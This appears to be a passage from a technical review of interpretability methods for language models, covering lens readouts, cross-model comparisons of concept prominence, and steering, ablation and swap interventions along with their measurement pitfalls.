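The target words also have to be single tokens in every model. If a word is a single token in only some models, the researcher should drop it from all of them, because otherwise the models' averages would cover different concepts. Tokenization also affects the number of positions. If one tokenizer splits a sentence into 10 tokens and another into 14, the second model has four more chances to produce a high best rank. Reading only the last token of each word gives both models the same number of chances.

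Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, use a score that doesn't compare ranks between models at all. They tested how well six models distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that merely sound alarming. For each prompt $p$, they read the J-lens at the last token and counted how many of the top 100 tokens at each layer were on a fixed list of safety words. $T(p)$ is the total over all layers, and the score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher total than a random harmless one:

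$$\text{AUC} = P\big[T(p_{\text{dangerous}}) > T(p_{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

Random guessing would score 0.5. A model with more layers has higher totals for both kinds of prompt, but only their order within the model matters. The score still depends somewhat on the model's vocabulary. If the tokenizer splits most of the safety words into pieces, the counts may be too low to separate the prompts even if the model's hidden states encode the danger.

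### Depth and width

Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model but less than halfway through an 80-layer one. Researchers usually give a layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth, and read the same number of evenly spaced layers in each model. Gurnee and colleagues read 25 layers. In the replication of Lindsey's copying experiment on 14 open models, the search covered 19 layers per model, the depth of the shallowest one. Using the same number keeps a search for the best layer from favouring deeper models.

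Fractional depth is a reasonable convention, but there is little evidence that layers at the same fraction have the same function in different models. Mazaheri copied hidden states from one prompt into another and looked for layers where this changed the answer as predicted without ruining the model's performance. These were layers 36 to 42 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B (0.56 to 0.66 of the depth) and layer 37 of 62 in Gemma-4-31B (0.60). The two models have almost the same number of layers, so their absolute layer numbers agree as well as the fractions do. A much shallower model would have been a better test, but Llama-3.1-8B solved the task too rarely for its results to be interpretable. In the 14-model replication, the gap usually emerged in the second half of the network, but the exact location depended on the model family. Each model should therefore be measured at its own workspace layers or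 its own peak.

Models also differ in width, the number of entries in a hidden state. The cosine similarity of two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.031 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.014 for 5,120, so a similarity of 0.05 is 1.6 standard deviations from zero in the narrower space and 3.6 in the wider one. Real hidden states aren't random, and a few massive activations can dominate the similarity, so the standard deviation has to be measured in each model.

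The replication did this by dividing each gap by its variation between sentences. If $g(c,s)$ is the gap in cosine similarity for concept $c$ and sentence $s$, at the layer where that concept's gap is largest, the normalised gap is

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{c=1}^{50}\frac{\text{mean}_s\, g(c,s)}{\text{sd}_s\, g(c,s)}$$

The normalised gap depends on both the size of an effect and its consistency. A model with an average gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 2, while a model with an average gap of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 3. The models rank in opposite order on the raw and normalised gaps, so a study should report both.

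### Why some quantities have to be excluded

The length of a hidden state depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose someone doubled every hidden state at layer 20 and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate. The model's outputs would be the same, but every length and inner product measured at that layer would change. If the hidden state is (3, 4) and the concept's direction is (1, 0), the projection is 3 and the cosine similarity is 0.6. Doubling the hidden state raises the projection to 6 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.6. Someone comparing raw projections would conclude that the concept had become twice as strong, even though the model behaves identically.

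Mazaheri gives the general argument. Each layer normalises its input before using it, so the input's length makes no difference to the result. For any positive numbers $a_\ell$, one can therefore construct a network that computes the same function but has the hidden states $\tilde h_\ell = a_\ell h_\ell$. Its averaged Jacobian is

$$\tilde J_\ell = \frac{a_L}{a_\ell}\, J_\ell$$

because the final hidden state is now $a_L$ times as long and the earlier one $a_\ell$ times as long. The J-lens multiplies the two:

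$$\tilde J_\ell\,\tilde h_\ell = \frac{a_L}{a_\ell}\,J_\ell\; a_\ell h_\ell = a_L\, J_\ell h_\ell$$

The final normalisation removes $a_L$, so every token keeps its score and rank, but the magnitude of the matrix $J_\ell$ changes. A researcher who used that magnitude to measure how strongly a layer influences the output could find a difference between two models, or between two layers of one model, that reflects only the choice of units.

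A numerical test on Qwen3.5-9B confirmed this. Doubling the hidden states from layer 20 onwards changed no output score by more than 0.000014 and no percentile rank by more than 0.000004, both within rounding error. It exactly doubled the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19. The test needs 32-bit arithmetic, since rounding in a common 16-bit format caused a drift of about 3%. The rescaled network needs an extra factor on its residual connections, so it isn't a standard transformer, but the argument only requires that it compute the same function as the original.

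Ranks, differences between token scores, cosine similarities, and projections divided by their own standard deviation at the same layer all stay the same when the hidden states are rescaled. Raw projections, lengths of hidden states and the size of the Jacobian change. The tuned lens has to be refitted after rescaling because its constant $b_\ell$ doesn't grow with the hidden state.

### Lens quality, hybrid designs and ability

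A concept can look less prominent in one model because that model's lens is worse. Mazaheri's comparison used lenses fitted for the study for phi-4 and Gemma-4-31B, and previously published lenses for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fitting of the Llama lens had stopped after 461 of a planned 1,000 prompts because the matrix had nearly stopped changing. The Qwen lens's name indicates 1,000 prompts, but it came without a record of the fitting. One Gemma 3 model was left out of the comparison partly because its published lens contained values too small for 16-bit arithmetic.

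The best remedy is to fit every lens the same way, then test it on concepts that each model certainly represents, such as the intermediate steps of questions it answers correctly. If the lens finds 90% of these steps in a large model and 50% in a small one, any difference in prominence probably comes partly from the lens. The logit lens is a useful check because it needs no fitting, though it also works better in some models than in others.

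Hybrid designs make layers harder to compare. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers have standard attention, in which each position can look up any earlier one directly. The other 48 use a gated delta net, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text. Both kinds of layer add their result to the same hidden state, so a lens can be applied after either, and the ranks are comparable with those from an ordinary model. Individual attention heads cannot be compared this way, because Mazaheri could examine them only in the 16 standard layers. The standard layers come at intervals of four, so a researcher who reads every fourth layer, rather than all of them, sees the hidden state after only one kind of layer.

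Mazaheri also excluded mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Changing the instruction may send tokens through different networks, which could change the hidden states for reasons unrelated to the concept. The largest model in the 14-model replication, Qwen3-235B, has this design, so both architecture and size change at the top of the size range.

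Finally, models differ in how well they do the task, so a comparison should either match accuracy across models as well as prompts, or include only the items that every model gets right.

### Prominence in larger Claude models

The main evidence that prominence rises with model size comes from results Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. They had Claude models of different sizes copy or read a text while silently thinking of a member of a category, evaluating an expression such as 3² − 2, or counting the characters in each line. For categories and expressions, a trial was a hit if the target reached the top of the J-lens readout at any layer and position. For line lengths, the score was the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true length.

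When the prompt included an instruction to think about the target, the rate tended to rise with model size. The rate was much lower, though not zero, when the prompt described the target as irrelevant. Without an instruction it was close to zero, so larger models don't produce more hits regardless of the prompt.

Greater ability could explain part of the trend. The number 7 can only appear in the readout for 3² − 2 if the model computes the answer, and larger models are usually better at arithmetic and counting. The categories are a better test because even a small model can identify an orange as a citrus fruit. Priming is another possible explanation, since for categories and expressions, mentioning the target worked almost as well as instructing the model to focus on it. If the effect of a mention also grows with model size, the trend may have little to do with following the instruction.

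The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. Gurnee and colleagues used five to eight phrasings for each type of instruction. On the line-length task, the precision of Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how they asked it to count. Researchers who test each model with a single phrasing could easily mistake a difference that large for an effect of model size.

The safety-word score from Prosvirnin and colleagues also rises with model size, at least at first. It was 0.895 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.973 for Qwen3-4B and 0.979 for Qwen3-8B, but the confidence intervals of the two larger models overlap. These models come from one family, which removes many of the differences found in other comparisons. The score can't exceed 1, so it may level off simply because it is close to that limit. It measures selectivity between kinds of prompt, so it supports the claim about prominence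 only indirectly.

Changes to a model's weights can affect its score more than its size does. A version of Qwen3-4B altered to remove its tendency to refuse requests scored 0.593, which is 0.38 below the original, although both have the same architecture and number of parameters. The 1.7B and 8B models differed by only 0.084. Part of the altered model's drop is expected, because the list of safety words includes words of refusal.

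### The instruction gap across models

Lindsey ran the copying experiment on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. In all of them, the concept was stronger under "think" than under "don't think", and the gap was typically larger in earlier or less capable models. This trend is across generations, not sizes. Claude Opus 3 counts as an early model here, although it was the largest of its generation. Lindsey warns that the models differ in many ways, so it is hard to identify the cause of any difference in results.

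The models also differed in how strongly they represented the concept at the last layer. In the Claude 3 models, the representation was still above the baseline, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word. In more recent models such as Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline, so it had practically no effect on the output. The gap between the concept and the baseline would therefore be smaller in the newer models if it were measured at the last layer or averaged over all layers, even if it was the same in the middle layers.

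The replication covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters. Every model represented the concept above the baseline in the "think" condition. In the "don't think" condition, the concept was close to the baseline and often slightly above it. The normalised gap showed no clear trend with size in either the Qwen or the Gemma family, but each family had too few models to rule out a moderate trend.

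The replication found the fading most clearly in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the two largest Qwen models it tested, and found none in the Tulu models. The fading also varied between concepts in the same model. In Qwen3-14B, "mirrors" faded to the baseline by the last layer, while "denim" stayed above it.

Lindsey suggested that the concept might fade because more capable models become more confident about the next token. To test this, the replicators used the logit lens to find the layer where each model became confident, and compared it with the layer where the concept declined. Models typically became confident before the concept declined, but across concepts the two layers were significantly related in only two models, and only weakly. This isn't strong evidence against the suggestion, because the confidence layer barely varied between concepts, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

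Training after the initial phase can also change the gap. Tulu 3 includes versions of each model from successive stages of training, so the replicators could compare models that differ only in their training. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the gap at both sizes tested. The evidence so far comes from only one family, but if this also happens in others, newer Claude models could have smaller gaps because of how Anthropic trained them, whatever their size.

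*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) also found no relationship between parameter count and its combined score for how well 25 open models can control their hidden states when instructed to.

Selectivity can also increase in one part of a network but not another. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, these shared neurons became more selective as the models grew, while the other neurons remained less selective. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore had only about three to five times as many shared neurons, which made up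 a smaller fraction of the total. An average over all neurons could hide the increase in selectivity. The study measured selectivity for input features, not an instruction gap, but the same problem could affect any measure that averages over a whole hidden state.

### One contrast, two rankings of the models

Mazaheri's comparison of four models shows how much the choice of score can matter. It measured how much more prominent a passage's real language was when the model had to identify that language to look up a letter than when the prompt supplied a language to use.

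Mazaheri reports the contrast in percentile rank and in a second score that still shows differences near the top of the ranking. Mazaheri doesn't name the second score in the comparison, but it is probably log-rank, because its value for Qwen3.6-27B is 1.31, while the frequency-matched margin for the same contrast is 4.05.

| Model | Contrast in percentile rank | Contrast in the second score | Accuracy when identifying the language | Accuracy when given a language |
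|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.086 | 0.17 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.050 | 1.31 | 94.0% | 100% |
| phi-4 (14B) | 0.043 | 1.39 | 51.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.035 | 1.54 | 61.0% | 100% |

The contrast is positive in every model under both scores, so the basic finding is robust. However, as model size increases, the contrast rises at every step when measured by percentile rank but falls at every step when measured by the second score. Someone who had used only one score could therefore have reported a consistent size trend whose direction depended on the score they chose.

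Some differences between neighbouring models are within the margin of error. But the confidence intervals clearly separate Gemma from the other three models, and Qwen from Llama, under both scores, so the changes in the order of these pairs are unlikely to be noise.

The reversal is possible because a change in percentile rank depends on how many places a token moves, while a change in log-rank depends on the factor by which its rank changes. In a vocabulary of 250,000, a move from rank 65,000 to rank 44,000 raises percentile rank by 0.084 and log-rank by 0.17, close to Gemma's values. In a vocabulary of 128,000, a move from rank 4,500 to rank 130 raises them by 0.034 and 1.54, close to Llama's. These ranks are only illustrations, because the real values are averages over many layers and passages. Still, they suggest that much of the contrast in Gemma comes from layers where the language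 ranks far from the top under both prompts. The cause could be the model or its lens.

Low accuracy also complicates the comparison. When asked to identify the language, phi-4 and Llama chose the right letter only 51.5% and 61% of the time, so their contrasts include many trials in which the model failed. Gemma and Qwen are the fairest pair to compare, since both did well on both prompts. Even for these two, which model has the larger contrast depends on which score is used.

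A related difference even changed sign between models. Mazaheri compared two prompts, one that supplied a language and one with a question about whether the passage contained a question mark. The real language's percentile rank was higher under the first prompt by 0.039 in Qwen, 0.178 in phi-4 and 0.029 in Llama, but lower by 0.059 in Gemma. Mazaheri attributes these differences more to accuracy on the individual prompts than to the models themselves, and doesn't draw a general conclusion from them.

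### Why the trends might differ

The three versions of the copying experiment differ in several ways at once:

| | Gurnee and colleagues | Lindsey | Replication on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude models of different sizes | Nine Claude models from several generations | 14 models from three families |
| Direction for the concept | J-lens vector of a token | Concept vector | Concept vector |
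| Score | Share of trials with the target at the top | Gap in cosine similarity | Gap in cosine similarity, divided by its spread |
| Copied tokens | Best position | Average | Average |
| Trend | Rises with size | Smaller in newer or more capable models | No clear trend with size |

The simplest explanation is that the studies measured different things. Gurnee and colleagues measured prominence under a positive instruction, while the other two studies measured the difference between two instructions. If the hit rate rose with model size from 50% to 70% under "think" and from 10% to 30% under "ignore", prominence would increase but the gap would stay at 40 percentage points, so the findings would be compatible. Lindsey's trend and the replication's result are also less contradictory than they look, since one compares model generations using raw gaps and the other compares model sizes using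 normalised gaps.

The measurement method may matter too, because the J-lens and a concept vector read largely different parts of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an instruction affects both parts. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, and they gave similar instructions for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. The imagined property's name typically rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens readout. They also measured the same property with a probe from which they had removed the part that the J-lens reads. This probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas text that really had the property moved it by three to six standard deviations.

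If instructions mostly affect what the J-lens reads, a concept vector could miss most of an increase with size. Concept vectors must pick up some of the effect of instructions, though, because they showed a gap in all the models in the other two studies. The experiment makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it involved properties of a text rather than a concept to keep in mind while copying.

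Differences between model families are harder to rule out. Gurnee and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the replication included no Claude models. Claude models might respond to such instructions more strongly as they get larger, while Qwen and Gemma models don't. Lindsey's results don't support this, but they can't exclude it, because the models differed in age and training as well as size.

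The prominence trend probably didn't arise by chance from the search over layers and positions, because Gurnee and colleagues read the same number of layers in each model and the same search found almost nothing without an instruction. However, the search favors brief peaks. Suppose a small model ranks the concept 5th at all ten tokens of a sentence, while a large model ranks it 1st at one token and 50th at the other nine. Only the large model has a hit, but its average log-rank is −1.53, compared with −0.70 for the small model. Larger models could therefore have more hits but a weaker average signal. This is a realistic possibility because Lindsey found that the concept often peaks at single tokens in Claude.

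None of these studies reports how both prominence and the instruction gap change with size in the same models. Gurnee and colleagues come closest. They plotted each model's hit rates under positive and negative instructions, but they describe a size trend only for the positive one. A direct test would use several sizes from one model family, with the same tokenizer and similar training, and measure the target's rank and its similarity to a concept vector on the same copied tokens. If prominence rose with size under both instructions but the gap didn't, the difference in measures would be enough to explain the results. If the gap rose when measured with the lens readout but not with the concept vector, the instrument would be the more likely cause.

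## Testing whether the model uses a concept that ranks high

A lens multiplies a copy of the hidden state by fixed matrices and ranks the results, while the model's later layers continue with the original. Those layers may or may not use the direction that produced the high rank. This is also true of the J-lens, because its matrix contains average effects over many unrelated texts. A high rank means that the direction usually makes the word more likely, but its effect in a given prompt may differ. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state, let the model continue from there and see whether its answer changes.

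### Adding, removing and swapping directions

There are three common ways to change a hidden state $h$. Adding a concept's direction $v$ with some strength $\alpha$ is called steering:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Removing the direction, or ablation, subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

A coordinate swap exchanges two concepts and leaves everything else alone. Put the J-lens vectors of the two concepts side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, where $s$ is the concept that the model has inferred and $t$ is its replacement. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the two coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, which are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ that best reproduce the hidden state. If $\sigma$ stands for exchanging the two numbers, then

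$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Suppose that "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" has the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The hidden state is (4.6, 0.8, 5), which is 4 times "spider" plus 1 times "ant", plus a third entry unrelated to either. The coordinates for the two concepts are therefore (4, 1). Swapping them gives (1, 4) and changes the hidden state to (3.4, 3.2, 5), with the third entry unchanged.

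Removing "spider" from the original state would instead give (0, 0.8, 5). This would also lower the inner product with "ant" from 3.4 to 0.64, so removing one concept can weaken others with similar directions.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token of the prompt about the animal that spins webs, and this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 legs to 6. The swap contains nothing about legs, so later layers probably retrieved the number of legs for whichever animal was represented in the hidden states.

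Alternatively, the direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers directly. In that case, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on a set of two-step questions and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which supports the first explanation.

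### How often swaps succeed

The set had 50 two-step questions, and the researchers picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept. A swap counted as a success if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for a change along two directions out of thousands, though at least 30% of swaps failed in every model.

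Some individual results are harder to explain as the swap simply making one word more likely. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the model's hidden states changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, replacing the English words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

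A further test applied the same swap to different questions. If later layers use a common direction for "France", swapping it for the "China" direction should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). When they doubled the strength of the swap, it ranked first in 101 (53%).

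Swaps failed mostly when the concept had been weak beforehand. The researchers measured a concept's strength as the cosine similarity between the unmodified hidden state and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest similarity and the most successful swaps, while number words had the lowest similarity and did poorly.

Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If the coordinates are 0.2 and 0.1, exchanging them changes almost nothing, so a failed swap on a weak concept hardly tests whether the model uses that concept. For number words, the model may calculate with small numbers in a way the J-lens doesn't capture, or the directions it uses for them may differ from those of the number tokens. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

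### A small part of the concept vector with a large effect

J-lens vectors account for only 6 to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part or the rest matters when the model reports a concept. They told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another from the same category, using either the J-lens part of the concept vectors or the rest.

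In a second experiment, the researchers did the same for 90 two-step questions. They built a direction for each intermediate concept from prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split that direction using 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of its variance.

| Direction used for the swap | New item in the top five outputs | New answer first on two-step questions |
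|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder has an effect by itself. Later layers could use the remainder to recompute the concept and write it along the J-lens directions. Holding the coordinates along those directions fixed prevents this, and doing so removed nearly all of the remainder's effect.

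The result for naming an item is less surprising than it looks, for two reasons. First, J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that tend to make the model say a word, so they should affect which word it says. Second, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size. Before rescaling, a part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%.

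The two-step questions are better evidence because the answer is a different word from the concept. The J-lens part again had the larger effect, but the remainder changed more than a quarter of the answers.

At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions together, except those of words the model was likely to output next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. So the model seems to need these directions most when it has to work something out without writing down its steps.

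### Concepts that appear without affecting the task

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Spanish passage example more fully, using eight passages whose language the prompt never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks.

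The researchers then swapped it for another language on the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the model's answers changed as follows:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
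| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

In nearly every trial, answers to the first four questions changed to match the swap, but the swap had little effect on continuation or the search for a change of language. No one could have distinguished these tasks using the readouts alone.

However, the swap changed the hidden states only at the question's tokens, so attention could still retrieve information about Spanish grammar and vocabulary from the passage's hidden states. The result therefore applies to the "Spanish" direction at the question's tokens and is weaker evidence about the same direction elsewhere.

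A related test with line lengths applied the swap at every position, replacing each number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model changed its answer from 46 to 65, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S. When continuing the text, the model still broke lines at the same point, but no numbers had appeared in the readout for that task, so there was little to swap.

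### Equal readouts with unequal effects

If prominence measured use, two changes that raise a concept's rank equally should affect the answer about equally. Mazaheri tested this in Qwen3.6-27B with the task in which a table assigns letters to languages. Suppose the passage is Japanese and the table lists Japanese as K and Turkish as Z. The researcher runs a second prompt with a Turkish passage and a different table, then copies part of the model's internal state from that run into the run on the Japanese prompt. If the copied part conveys "Turkish" and the model uses it, the model should look up Turkish in the original table and answer Z.

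Mazaheri copied one of three things at layer 39: the whole hidden state, the output of that layer's attention, or the output of a single attention head. Over 80 pairs of prompts, these copies raised the log-rank of the copied language by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63), but their effects on the answer differed. Copying the whole hidden state raised the predicted letter's score relative to the other wrong letters by 2.56, while copying the attention output raised it by only 0.44 and copying the single head's output by only 0.35. The model gave the predicted letter in 29 of the 80 pairs with the whole hidden state, in one with the attention output and in none with the single head.

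Within each kind of copying, pairs with a larger shift in the readout had only a slightly larger effect on the answer, with correlations of 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08. Mazaheri concludes that the readout carries some information about use but is uncalibrated as a measure of it, which seems right. Copying the whole hidden state also copies everything else the model had computed by layer 39, so a larger effect is expected, but the rank of one concept doesn't measure that other content. The comparison covers one model, one task and one way of pairing the prompts.

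The experiment also shows how easily a damaged model can look like a successful intervention. With four possible letters, a model that has lost track of the task and guesses will give the predicted letter 25% of the time. Compared with the unmodified run, where it almost never gives that letter, this looks like a strong effect. Mazaheri reports that one early run produced six false positives this way. The remedy is to subtract the average rate of the other wrong letters:

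$$\text{effect} = P(\text{predicted letter}) - \text{average } P(\text{other wrong letter})$$

If the model guesses at random, both terms are 25% and the effect is zero.

Mazaheri also reports accuracy after each intervention. It fell from 92% to about 55% at layer 39 and to around 20% from layer 48 onwards, where the model chose the unrelated letters nearly as often as it would by guessing. Accuracy counts the original letter as correct, so even a perfect substitution would reduce it, and the drop at layer 39 alone isn't a sign of damage. The rate of unrelated letters is a better guide to whether the model still does the task.

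### Whether the concept's direction carries the effect

Since the whole hidden state contains much more than the language, Mazaheri also copied the state with the language's lens direction removed. At layer 39, this lowered the rate of predicted letters by 11 to 19 percentage points (33 to 46% of the original rate), depending on how the prompts were paired. Removing a random direction of the same size changed the rate by about one point at most.

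The directions of the 20 languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, so removing "Turkish" also removed part of "Japanese". To check whether this overlap explained the effect, Mazaheri removed only the part of the direction that no other language shared, and the effect was just as large. The lens direction therefore contributes to the answer specifically for the language it names. But more than half of the effect remained after its removal, and the study doesn't identify what produced the remainder.

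The result also depends on what replaces the removed content. In another test, Mazaheri replaced the entire hidden state at layer 39 with either zeros or the average hidden state over other prompts with the same instruction. The average keeps what those prompts share and removes what is specific to one passage. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, over 50 prompts for each instruction.

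| Replacement | Name the language | Look up its letter | Find a question mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state | −60 | −12 | +8 |
| Zeros | −44 | −64 | −50 |

With the average, accuracy fell only on the tasks that require the language, but with zeros it fell by at least 44 points on all three tasks. A researcher who used only zeros and tested only the language tasks could have mistaken general damage for evidence that the layer holds the language.

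### Predicting where steering works

Interventions take more computation than readouts, so it would help to know in advance where they will succeed. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the logit lens can predict this. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the lens's top token at a given layer is the correct answer:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{\text{prompts with the correct token ranked first at layer } \ell}{\text{all prompts}}$$

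This is a top-1 hit rate. The steering vector is the average hidden state over prompts with a target answer (such as "9" in arithmetic) minus the average over prompts with other answers. Billa added it to the hidden states for those other prompts and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose.

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest hit rate at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the concept of a continent reached a hit rate of 0.70, and steering it raised the target's probability by 0.77. Concepts related to odd and even numbers had hit rates below 0.05, and steering them typically raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. For a given concept, the hit rate also predicted which layers steering would work at, with correlations between 0.63 and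 0.92.

These figures overstate how well the lens distinguishes between concepts it can read. Many concepts had a hit rate and a steering effect near zero, which raises the correlation. Among concepts with a hit rate above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 or higher in Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. Hit rate and steering effect also both increase with depth. After controlling for the layer number, the correlation across layers in Gemma fell from 0.78 to 0.51. In a less uniform set of concepts, with different numbers of answers and prompt formats, Billa found no significant correlation across concepts (0.18).

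Some exceptions suggest further checks. One concept about odd and even numbers had a hit rate of 0.27, but steering raised the probability of "odd" by only 0.003, because the steering vector didn't point towards that token. Gender had a hit rate of 0.50 and an effect of 0.012. Billa attributes the small effect to the target "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, but that still left plenty of room for an increase.

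The logit lens was better than the tuned lens for choosing which layer to steer. On Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest logit lens hit rate achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five concepts. The tuned lens found the best layer only for the fifth, geography, where steering at the logit lens's choice had almost no effect. A trained probe didn't help because it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

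According to Billa, the logit lens succeeds because steering works through the same final step. In late layers, an added vector passes almost directly to the unembedding matrix, so it raises the target's probability if it points towards the target's row. The hit rate is therefore useful to someone who wants the model to output a word, but it is limited as evidence that the model uses a concept, because directions close to the output score better on the test. A concept such as "spider" can be necessary for the answer "8" at a layer where neither the logit lens nor this kind of steering would detect it.

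### Measuring along the direction one has added

Some studies add a direction to the hidden state and then use a readout to check whether the state has moved towards the concept. The addition itself guarantees part of that movement. If the hidden state is (3, 4) and the concept's direction is (1, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding (2, 0) changes the hidden state to (5, 4) and raises the similarity to 0.78 before the model does any further computation.

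Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, separates this part from the rest:

$$\Delta\cos_{\text{measured}} = \Delta\cos_{\text{geometric}} + \Delta\cos_{\text{dynamic}}$$

The geometric part is the increase in similarity from adding the vector to a stored hidden state from an unmodified run. The dynamic part is the rest of the measured increase, which comes from the model's own computation. Suppose the hidden state in the example ends up with a similarity of 0.747 instead of 0.78. The measured increase is then 0.147, the geometric part is 0.181 (123% of the measured increase), and the dynamic part is −0.034.

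Zhao measured the same proportion in Qwen3.5-0.8B after adding a vector meant to make the model's answers more concise. At the layer where Zhao added the vector, the geometric part was 123% of the increase, so the model's own computation slightly counteracted it. From the fifth layer after that onwards, Zhao attributes the entire increase to the dynamic part.

The model may not have transformed everything it received, because residual connections also carry an added vector forward unchanged. Five layers after the addition, the overall change in the hidden state still had a cosine similarity of 0.42 with the added vector, and at the last layer the similarity was 0.18. A readout from a later layer is better evidence than one from the layer where the vector was added, but it isn't fully independent of the addition.

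The choice of target words can introduce a second circularity. Zhao made the vector from a written description of the concise style and measured its effect on tokens taken from that same description. Vectors for other styles serve as a control, and Zhao reports that they kept 94 to 99% of the effect. But these percentages compare the scores themselves, not the increases over a random vector. The final similarity was 0.124 with the matching vector, 0.116 to 0.121 with the others and 0.103 with a random one, so the other styles produced 62 to 86% of the matching vector's increase. The readout therefore mostly doesn't distinguish conciseness from other styles such as honesty.

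The readout can keep improving while the model's output deteriorates. As Zhao raised the strength from 0.1 to 1.5, the rank of the target tokens in the last layer improved from 1,684 to 274, but the average answer shrank from 209 characters to 42. Beyond a strength of about 1.0, the output became fragmentary or empty. The study covers two models with fewer than a billion parameters, and answers became significantly shorter in only one of them. The decomposition is simple arithmetic and applies to a model of any size.

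A measurement that doesn't use the added direction avoids the problem. In the spider example, the researcher changes "spider" and observes the number of legs the model gives.

### What success and failure establish

If adding a direction changes the answer, later layers can respond to that direction, but it may never occur in normal use. For example, Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to the hidden states on a user's message and told the model that someone might have implanted a thought. In most such trials, the model named the implanted concept when it reported the thought, not earlier in its reply. This shows that the model can report a concept that a researcher implants, but not that it had been using the concept of lightning.

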